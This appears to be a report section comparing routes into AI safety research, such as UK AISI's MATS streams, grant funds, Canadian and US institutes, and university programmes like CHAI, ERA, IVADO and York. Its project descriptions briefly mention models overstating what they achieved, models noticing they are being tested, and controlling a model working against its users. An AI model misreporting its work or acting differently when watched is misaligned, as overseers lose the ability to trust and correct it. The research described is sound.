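Newcomers can work with UK AISI's red team through a MATS stream in London. The team attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, testing both the safeguards that companies put on their models and the models' own behaviour. According to MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team*, fellows choose from a set of project directions and have some freedom in how they pursue them. They might build automated attacks on safeguards or test methods for keeping control of a model that is working against its users.

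Two of the six mentors, Alexandra Souly and Robert Kirk, also offer a second stream on alignment. MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* gives examples of its projects, including measuring how often models overstate what they have achieved on long, difficult tasks and comparing ways of detecting whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. Fellows get one or two hours a week alone with a mentor. The team tests models from several leading companies before release, which few other employers do, so fellows can learn skills that are hard to pick up at a university.

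Both streams ask for hands-on machine learning experience and "a mission-driven mindset", and welcome people at various career stages. UK AISI's researchers can set these criteria, but applicants must also pass MATS's screening.

The mentors' own biographies are some of the best public evidence of how UK AISI's research staff entered the field:

| Mentor | Earlier AI safety programme, internship or student group |
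|---|---|
| Xander Davies | Founded and led the Harvard AI Safety Team |
| Alexandra Souly | Intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Giorgi Giglemiani | Researcher at LASR Labs |
| Asa Cooper Stickland | MATS fellow under Owain Evans |
| Robert Kirk | None listed (doctorate at University College London) |
| Eric Winsor | None listed (engineering degree at the University of Michigan) |

Four of the six list some earlier contact with AI safety, but only two, Giglemiani and Cooper Stickland, list training in an EA-founded programme. The other contacts were a centre founded by academics, where Souly was an intern, and a student AI safety group, which may or may not have ties to effective altruism.

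Even one-third is high compared with the labs' mentors at MATS, none of whom mentions having been a MATS fellow. Six people are too few for a firm comparison, but the difference may arise because UK AISI was founded only in 2023, when the fellowships had already begun to produce trained researchers, while many of the labs' mentors were established before MATS existed.

The six are also an unusual sample of the institute's staff, because someone who enjoyed being a MATS fellow is more likely to volunteer as a mentor there. Cooper Stickland has mentored for Pivotal and SPAR as well as MATS, and before that was a postdoctoral researcher at New York University with Sam Bowman, one of the nine mentors Anthropic's fellowship shares with MATS. The share of people with this kind of history could be much lower among the institute's more than 100 technical staff.

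### Supervisors at LASR Labs and projects for GovAI

UK AISI staff also supervise at LASR Labs. Three of the nine supervisors LASR Labs names from its current and previous cohorts work at the institute: David Africa, Magda Dubois and Satvik Golechha. Each is on a different team, so the arrangement doesn't depend on a single manager. LASR Labs hasn't yet named the supervisors for its next round, which starts in January 2027, but it expects some to come from the institute again.

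People also move from fellowships to government institutes. LASR Labs lists UK AISI first among the places where its former participants work. One of them, Giglemiani, joined UK AISI after LASR Labs and now helps to choose and train MATS fellows. LASR Labs and MATS are both EA-founded programmes.

UK AISI supplies projects rather than mentors to a third programme, GovAI's fellowship. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists the institute among the organisations that submitted projects for its fellows in summer 2026. The applied track covers work other than traditional research, such as writing policy memos or building internal tools.

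In these borrowed fellowships, the host organisation advertises the places and runs admissions, and UK AISI contributes supervision or a problem to work on. The institute has practical reasons to prefer this, because it gets help from junior researchers without creating civil service posts and can watch people work before they apply for jobs. It may not intend to favour effective altruists, but someone who wants to work with UK AISI before being ready for a job there will usually have to apply to an EA-founded programme.

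### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's grants reach a much wider group. The institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced over £15 million for the project, along with up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026.

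The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI. The institute assessed applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, how far others could act on the results, and the team's ability. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 of all applications. The successful teams come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is far fewer than the 42 countries the applications came from, although 60 grants could hardly have covered them all evenly.

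Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If all £27 million went on grants, the average would be about £450,000. Many recipients are established in other subjects. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The fund doesn't require recipients to complete a fellowship, and researchers this established have little need of one.

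Before the final assessment, UK AISI's staff also helped shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets. This help is especially useful to outsiders, who may have a good idea but not know how the field expects them to justify it.

The grants can also create openings for newcomers. Suppose an economics professor wins £450,000 and uses it to employ two postdoctoral researchers. UK AISI has approved the project, but the professor runs the hiring. The people hired may never have heard of MATS, and their referees may be other economists. The professor might also hire a former MATS fellow who already knows the subject. UK AISI has published the list of awardees, so a researcher could ask each team whom it hired.

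The money comes from 16 bodies, including the British, Canadian and Australian governments' institutes, several public research funders and four technology companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services). OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. Coefficient Giving, which supported all six of the EA-founded programmes described earlier, is not among the 16. A few of the smaller backers specialise in AI safety and may have ties to effective altruism that the list doesn't show, but no single philanthropist could close the fund by withdrawing.

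UK AISI also names seven expert advisers. Five are university professors and one works at Google DeepMind. The seventh is Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and has mentored for both MATS and Astra. Another adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the first 60 grants. Bengio may have had no part in that decision, because the advisers' stated job is to guide the fund's direction, while expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. For recruitment, it would matter more whether the reviewers came from the field's usual circles, but the institute doesn't appear to have named them.

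The programme is closed for now. In February the government promised a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. It expects to offer other academic grants.

UK AISI also has a smaller scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, which promises decisions within 12 weeks, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*. UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists grants of £50,000 to £200,000, open only to people affiliated with universities, research bodies and nonprofits. A newcomer without such an affiliation can't apply, whereas most fellowships don't require one.

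### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a British government initiative, separate from LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research). It began in late 2024 with £8.22 million of public money, according to the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2024). Its partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and UK AISI, according to Plexal, a company that also takes part.

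LASR does train researchers. Plexal's *LASR work commences* quotes a plan to support a first cohort of ten doctoral students at Oxford from across the mathematical and physical sciences. LASR says it works with universities on doctoral programmes for people interested in AI security, though its website currently lists no places.

A doctorate takes years, so this programme is not a fellowship in the sense used here. But it is a government-funded route into a neighbouring field, and no organisation from the effective altruism movement appears among its partners. Its students study how to protect AI systems from attack, including hidden risks in the models and software that developers take from others. They could move into AI safety without having attended an EA-founded programme.

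UK AISI has ties to two organisations known as LASR, which makes them easy to confuse. "LASR" on a CV could mean 13 weeks at an EA-founded programme or a doctorate with a government laboratory, so anyone counting how people entered the field would need to check which.

### Canada's professors and postdocs

Canada gave most of the work to its existing universities. Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that the federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and awarded C$27 million for research to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. CIFAR is a research charity that also manages the country's AI strategy.

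Catherine Régis, a health law specialist at the Université de Montréal, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, direct the programme. They work with a research council of nine other members. According to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, those nine come from the three national AI institutes (Vector in Toronto, Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton), the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia.

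CIFAR announced the first ten Catalyst Grants in June 2025. Each provides C$100,000 for one year and supports up to two postdoctoral researchers, whom CIFAR calls AI Safety Postdoctoral Fellows (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Of the three institutes, Canada's therefore comes closest to having its own safety fellowship. But the grants go to professors, so a would-be fellow needs a doctorate and a professor who wants to hire them.

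The scheme is also small, as ten grants could support at most 20 postdoctoral fellows, compared with more than 200 fellows at Anthropic. C$100,000 is also little money for two people, given that a fellow at Anthropic in Canada would have received about C$75,000 for four months at the rate the company offered for most of 2026.

Most of the projects concern harms that already exist. One professor is building a tool to detect foreign interference in politics, another is designing safeguards for automated chemistry laboratories, and a third is studying how image generators memorise private data. Lowey reports that the directors chose to begin with current and emerging risks rather than whether a much more intelligent AI could threaten human survival. An applicant who has spent a year in an AI risk reading group would have little advantage here over someone who has studied disinformation.

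Some of this independence comes from the programme's broader definition of safety. A project on private data might not count as AI safety at MATS. But the programme also covers work that a MATS mentor would recognise as AI safety, such as Bengio's work on a system to monitor AI agents and Gillian Hadfield's use of debate to teach agents about human norms.

Four more Canadian projects joined through the UK-led Alignment Project in February 2026. Each receives C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes their methods as drawing on game theory, statistics and physics. One of the four professors, Yonatan Kahn, will use simulated data from particle physics to study how models learn. A physicist with no background in AI safety could plausibly work on that project, but would probably have scored lower for distant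 experience under the MATS formula for summer 2026.

Canada's programme is more clearly independent of effective altruism in its founders, funders and operator than any other programme here, but it selects from a network of its own. Each of the first ten projects includes at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a title that CIFAR gives to leading AI researchers. Eleven of the 16 professors named on those projects hold the title, as do three of the four in the later group and both of the programme's directors. Researchers this prominent would do well in most competitions. But a professor new to the network may find it as hard to enter as a chemist finds MATS, and the postdoctoral researchers will mostly come from the research groups of people already in it.

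CIFAR's announcements name neither the reviewers who chose the projects nor the postdoctoral fellows, so some of the fellows may have attended EA-founded programmes before a professor hired them.

### Recruitment at US CAISI

The Commerce Department created the US institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. NIST now calls it CAISSI and refers to AI as "SI", after an executive order. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order as renaming AI "super intelligence".

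In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited engineers, biologists, cybersecurity specialists and others to fill in a short form, and mentioned federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and work with nonprofits. US CAISI filled at least one technical post using direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip some of the usual federal steps when it is severely short of candidates. This can speed up hiring, but it also gives managers more freedom to choose people they know.

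As of September 30, 2026, none of the six teams was hiring. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* also says that employees must be US citizens, a stricter rule than UK AISI's for technical staff. One team still takes people through the NRC Research Associateship Program, currently the clearest way for a newcomer to work at US CAISI. The National Academies run the program, with application rounds in February and August. This fellowship is also borrowed, but from a scientific body with no evident link to effective altruism.

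Constellation lists US CAISI among the employers of fellows from Astra's first cohort, but doesn't say how many went there or whether the programme helped them get the job. Fellows who were US citizens could have applied through the normal federal process.

### Press claims about effective altruists, 2023–24

In October 2023, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* reported that two people involved in the taskforce, which later became UK AISI, had ties to effective altruism. It linked David Krueger and Paul Christiano to the movement through grants, past work or their own statements, and reported that others involved had links to technology companies. The article argued that these interests might lead the taskforce to neglect harms that AI was already causing.

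The responsible department did not respond to questions for the article. The taskforce had said in its first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. That policy addresses financial interests better than shared beliefs or friendships.

The article's evidence concerned a few advisers and researchers, so little can be inferred from it about how the institute later recruited more than 100 technical staff. The later evidence from MATS and LASR Labs is more useful here because it concerns the people who now train newcomers.

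Lazzaro (2023) summarised a *Politico* investigation that found Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The government hosted fellows whom an outside organisation chose and paid. A critic at the Project on Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that mattered to their funder. The Horizon Institute, which places such fellows, replied that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Even if it does not, applicants might share an outlook because of where they heard about the fellowship.

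In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources who said NIST staff had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to the US institute. Some feared that an association with effective altruism could damage the agency's objectivity. One source alleged that the department had rushed the hiring. VentureBeat added that members of Congress from both parties had criticised NIST for not announcing a competitive process for planned research grants. One of those grants might have gone to RAND, a think tank that VentureBeat linked to the movement.

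Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to test models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, though he also took the staff's reported concerns seriously. The Commerce Department went ahead with the appointment in April. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* reproduces an official statement that called the institute's new leaders "the best in their fields". Ars Technica looked for public announcements from NIST staff who were considering leaving and found none. The department doesn't comment on staffing, so the reported threats to leave remain unconfirmed.

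A rushed appointment or an uncompetitive grant would be a fault in the selection process regardless of who benefited. Christiano's beliefs would matter to recruitment only if they affected whom the institute hired afterwards, and the reports contained no evidence that they did.

*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the 2025 renaming of the US institute as part of a shift in emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute, and then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Anthropic had listed Burns in January as a possible mentor for its fellows.

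Accounts differ on why Burns left US CAISI. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. If so, ties that would help someone get a fellowship counted against Burns at US CAISI. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that Fall resigned in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

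## University centres as entry routes

British and Canadian public money for AI safety research goes largely to universities, which also recruit newcomers themselves. But being based at a university doesn't show that a programme is independent of effective altruism. MATS, for example, started inside a Stanford initiative. A funder close to the movement can pay for a new research centre, an outside charity can run a fellowship in the same town as a university, and professors can appoint people under the same rules as in any other subject. These arrangements give very different results on the five tests of lineage.

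### Interns at Berkeley

The internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is the closest university equivalent to a fellowship. It lasts 12 to 16 weeks, and most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, an entry on the EA Opportunities Board. CHAI offered $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 for remote work. It preferred research experience but did not require it.

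Academics founded CHAI, but Open Philanthropy put about $5.6 million into its launch in 2016, so its founders and funders are mixed evidence of independence from effective altruism. Smaller ties include Stuart Russell's assistant, who works at CHAI but is employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research on threats to human survival. Acelas counts CHAI and MATS among the organisations where the field built up skills and contacts before 2022.

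CHAI's own staff run the selection. In one past round they reviewed applicants' motivation, research potential, grades, experience and programming ability, then set an online programming test and interviewed those who passed. Grades give applicants from outside the field a way to show ability without a well-known referee. But CHAI has also advertised in the field's usual places. CHAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute jointly issued one early call for interns. In *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15*, CHAI's assistant director, martinfukui (2019), asked LessWrong readers to share the internship announcement because the centre relied partly on word of mouth.

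CHAI profiles ten possible mentors, most of them doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Some study subjects that would be unusual at MATS, such as fairness in healthcare and the effects of recommendation algorithms on political polarisation. Several earlier mentors have closer links to EA-founded programmes. Scott Emmons, who worked with at least seven former interns, is now on one of MATS's mentor lists. Daniel Filan, who worked with four, became a research manager at MATS. Both trained at Berkeley first, so in these cases an academic centre supplied staff to MATS.

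CHAI's *Our People* includes biographies of 60 former interns. They list these links to the movement or the field around it:

| Link in the biography | Former interns |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 8 |
| A student group on AI safety or the long-run future, but not effective altruism | 6 |
| The Future of Humanity Institute, but neither of the above | 4 |
| None of these | 42 |

The 42 include a materials scientist who had studied fuel cells, a doctoral student researching how drivers respond to route-planning apps, and a software engineer who had spent three years on search rankings. They also include a few people with other safety experience, such as a researcher who had worked on language model safety at New York University.

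The count could be too high, because two of the four people with links to the Future of Humanity Institute may have worked there after CHAI. It could also be too low, because some biographies omit ties to the movement. Erik Jenner's intern biography mentions a passion for effective altruism, but Jenner's later biography as a doctoral student doesn't. None of CHAI's 20 doctoral students mentions effective altruism in a current biography, but Jenner's example shows that this is weak evidence that they have no ties to it. Still, 70% of the interns list none of these links, which is reasonable evidence that CHAI recruits from outside the movement as well as from within it.

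Most of the biographies date from the internship, so it is hard to say where interns usually went next. At least four became doctoral students at CHAI: Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Julian Yocum and Michelle Li. Three other past interns, Joe Benton, Neel Nanda and Alexandra Souly, now mentor at MATS.

CHAI also has its own academic network. Five of its former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers are assistant professors, at MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Oregon State and the University of Southern California. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the one at MIT, supervised Yocum before Yocum's doctorate at Berkeley and took on another former intern, Stephen Casper, as a doctoral student. Knowing the right professor may help applicants to CHAI much as knowing the right AI safety researcher helps applicants to MATS.

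### ERA's Cambridge address

ERA calls its main programme the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, but it has no evident formal tie to the University of Cambridge. Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, founded the fellowship within the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, which became a student group after ERA split off.

A job advertisement from June 2026 lists ERA as a registered charity. It has its own board and staff, and a licence to sponsor visas, so fellows from abroad don't need sponsorship from the university. Fellows work in ERA's own office in the city centre.

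The remaining links are informal or limited. Some mentors work at the university, and ERA's *Technical AI Governance Forum* names the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, as a partner. *ERA*, a notice from C2D3, the university's data science centre, advertises the summer 2026 fellowship. None of this suggests that the university pays for the fellowship or chooses the fellows.

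When Shiralkar announced the split on the EA Forum, one reader advised keeping "Cambridge" in the organisation's name for its prestige. Shiralkar replied that dropping it would make it easier to run programmes elsewhere, but kept "Cambridge" in the fellowship's name. An employer who sees that name on a CV could easily mistake the fellowship for a university appointment.

ERA's funding shows its origins more clearly. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)* (2023) records a grant of about £662,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended as part of its work on "growing and empowering the EA community". A year later Good Ventures gave about £612,000 more, under a heading about preparing people to work on global catastrophic risks. The new heading fits ERA's change of focus from threats to human survival in general to AI. But the first grant is unusually direct evidence,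 because the funder itself counted the fellowship among its efforts to build the movement.

Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* reports that ERA chose 31 fellows from more than 600 applicants in 2023. For winter 2027, ERA planned to take 30 to 35. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, applicants spend about two hours writing short essays, and roughly the top fifth get an interview. ERA contacts referees only for applicants who reach a second interview, so a well-known referee can't get anyone a first interview but could still affect the choice among finalists.

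ERA, like MATS, uses language models in the first stage of selection. Under ERA's *Privacy & Data Protection Policy*, staff write scoring rules and test them on a random sample of applications, and a language model then scores the rest. People make the decisions and look for low-scoring applicants who might still suit the fellowship.

Anyone over 18 can apply to the ERA fellowship, but news of it still spreads partly through the effective altruism (EA) movement. In *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, Reuben (2026) asked EA Forum readers to encourage others to apply, since people are more likely to do so when someone recommends it. ERA is an EA-founded programme in a university town, and its results on the five tests would be much the same if it were in London.

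### A professor's letter in Montréal

IVADO, an AI research consortium that works with five Québec universities, offers about ten postdoctoral posts a year. The Canadian government funds them through the Canada First Research Excellence Fund. According to IVADO, each post lasts two years and pays C$80,000 a year, including benefits. Applicants for the current round, which closed on November 22, 2026, must normally have finished their doctorate less than three years before the funding starts.

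IVADO's staff check eligibility, and a committee of outside researchers ranks the applications on publications, academic excellence, earlier awards and the quality of the project. Committee members may not have a conflict of interest with any applicant. Among equally qualified candidates, IVADO favours women and people whose doctorates come from outside Québec. It also tries to spread the posts across the five universities.

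But each application needs a letter of support from the professor who will supervise the work, and in this round a professor may support only one applicant. If six people approach the same professor, five never reach the committee or appear in any figures IVADO might publish. An applicant who knows nobody in Montréal therefore has to impress a professor first, probably by email.

IVADO limits favouritism by not letting applicants be supervised by the professor who directed their doctorate or one who already supervises them as a postdoctoral researcher. MATS and the labs do not appear to have a similar rule. As far as MATS's published rules show, its mentors may rank someone they have worked with before.

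Judging by its funders, operator and selection method, IVADO looks independent of effective altruism, but it is less certain that it offers a way into AI safety. The scheme supports "robust, reasoning and responsible" AI and its adoption, and welcomes applicants from the social sciences and humanities. IVADO (2026) named 11 recipients in its third cohort and described projects on model robustness, healthcare, mobility and energy. A researcher who makes hospital software more reliable does useful safety work in the ordinary sense, but may never encounter the questions that MATS fellows study.

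### Doctorates in safety engineering at York

The University of York's doctoral centre, SAINTS, focuses entirely on safety. The university's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023) describes it as one of 12 centres that share £117 million from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. UKRI pays each centre's full costs for five yearly intakes of students on four-year doctorates, starting with the 2024–25 intake.

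York's idea of safety comes from engineering. The centre's director, Ibrahim Habli, was already research director of a programme on assuring autonomous systems, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity. Assurance means gathering evidence that a system, such as an aircraft or a medical device, is safe enough to use. The centre partners with NATS, Britain's air traffic control company, and the two had already run joint projects for five years, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*. This professional network is older than MATS and has no evident connection to it.

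Students come from computer science, philosophy, law, sociology and economics. They have university supervisors and, where possible, mentors from partner organisations. The University of York advertises through its website, academic job boards and open webinars. The barriers are also those of an ordinary doctorate. York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) offered £20,780 to a student with a law background who qualified for home fees, a requirement that excludes most people from abroad.

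It is less clear how many students York admits each year. An average share of the £117 million would be £9.75 million, or £1.95 million per intake. At the 2025 rate, four years of stipends would cost about £83,000 per student, so the grant could support at most 23 new students a year, and fewer after tuition and staff costs. Money from partners could add some places.

### What each route asks of applicants

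| | CHAI internship | ERA | IVADO | York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12–16 weeks | 10 weeks | Two years | Four years full time |
| Pay | $5,000 a month in Berkeley | £10,000 in total | C$80,000 a year, including benefits | £20,780 a year (law, 2025) |
| Research record | Helpful | Helpful | Recent doctorate, with publications assessed | Background in the subject |
| Who decides | CHAI's staff and mentors | ERA's staff | A professor, then outside researchers | The university |
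| Places | Unclear | 30–35 in winter 2027 | About ten a year | Unclear |

These terms should attract different people. An engineer who isn't sure about AI safety can take ten weeks off work to try it, but is much less likely to give up four years' salary. ERA pays £1,000 a week, and the York studentship pays about £400. ERA's fellowship also suits people at the start of their careers. More than 60% of its 2022 fellows were undergraduates, whom IVADO could not consider.

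Selection methods also reward different things. ERA says it values "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility above all else", which means applicants should show how they reached a view and how sure they are of it. Anyone can learn to write this way, but "reasoning transparency" is a common phrase in effective altruism, and EA Forum readers will have seen many examples of such writing. A publication record takes years to build, but a biologist or a lawyer can do so without knowing how AI safety researchers talk.

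The academic routes are not more open overall, because they exclude people without the right degree and favour those whose earlier universities gave them time and help to publish. A self-taught programmer with no degree might do well at ERA but would be ineligible for IVADO. The different barriers probably bring in different people, but this is an inference from the rules, since neither IVADO nor York appears to have published data on its entrants' earlier contact with AI safety.

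### People who have used both

At CHAI and Cambridge, at least, the two kinds of route are closely connected:

| Person | University route | Role in an EA-founded programme |
|---|---|---|
| Johannes Treutlein | CHAI intern, then doctoral student | MATS fellow between the two |
| Richard Moulange | Doctoral candidate at Cambridge | GovAI summer fellow, then research manager at ERA |
| Erik Jenner | CHAI intern, then doctoral student | MATS mentor |
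| Stephen Casper | CHAI intern, then doctoral student at MIT | ERA mentor |
| Max Kaufmann | CHAI intern | Committee member of ERA's parent group |

Only Treutlein and Moulange clearly trained on both routes. Jenner and Casper trained at universities and then mentored in the fellowships, according to MATS's *AI Oversight + Control* and ERA's *2024 Mentors*. Kaufmann had joined the Cambridge group before going to CHAI. People with several roles are easier to find, so these five are not a representative sample, but they show that a university post and an EA-founded fellowship are often stages in one career.

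Dylan Cope, by contrast, came to CHAI from King's College London, as a student at another of UKRI's doctoral centres, the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI. The centre specialises in symbolic AI, in which programs reason from explicit statements that people can check, according to its *Training the next generation of experts*. Cope's biography mentions no EA-founded programme. The British doctoral centres can therefore lead to mainstream AI safety research, though we can't tell from one student how often they do.

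### Whether a doctorate is comparable with a fellowship

A doctoral student spends years learning to do independent research, whereas a fellow completes one project and finds out whether the work suits them. It would therefore be unfair to rank York against ERA by papers per student or by the share of people in safety jobs a year after starting. York's first full-time students won't normally finish until 2028.

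University centres and fellowships can be compared more fairly on recruitment, because both select newcomers and we can ask who decides and on what evidence. Comparing CHAI's internship with a fellowship needs no such justification, because it is about as long as a MATS placement.

A doctorate lasts long enough for students to take a fellowship partway through, and ERA specifically invites doctoral students, so it is hard to count entrants by route. If a York doctoral graduate joins UK AISI in 2028, the doctorate may have been the way in, or the student may have met a future manager during ten weeks at ERA in the second year. A university place can also depend on money from a funder close to effective altruism. Usman Anwar, an ERA mentor in 2024, was a doctoral student at Cambridge with a fellowship from Open Philanthropy.

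Among these programmes, only CHAI offers much direct evidence about its participants, and that evidence suggests a mixed pool. York has the strongest claim to recruit from outside effective altruism, since its money, director and industrial partner all come from outside the movement, but this is evidence about how the centre works, not who its students are. There is also good evidence that IVADO is independent, but not that its programme is relevant to AI safety. Its 11 recipients are named, so a researcher could look up their earlier training and current projects in a day or two. For York, the researcher would first have to ask the university who its students are.
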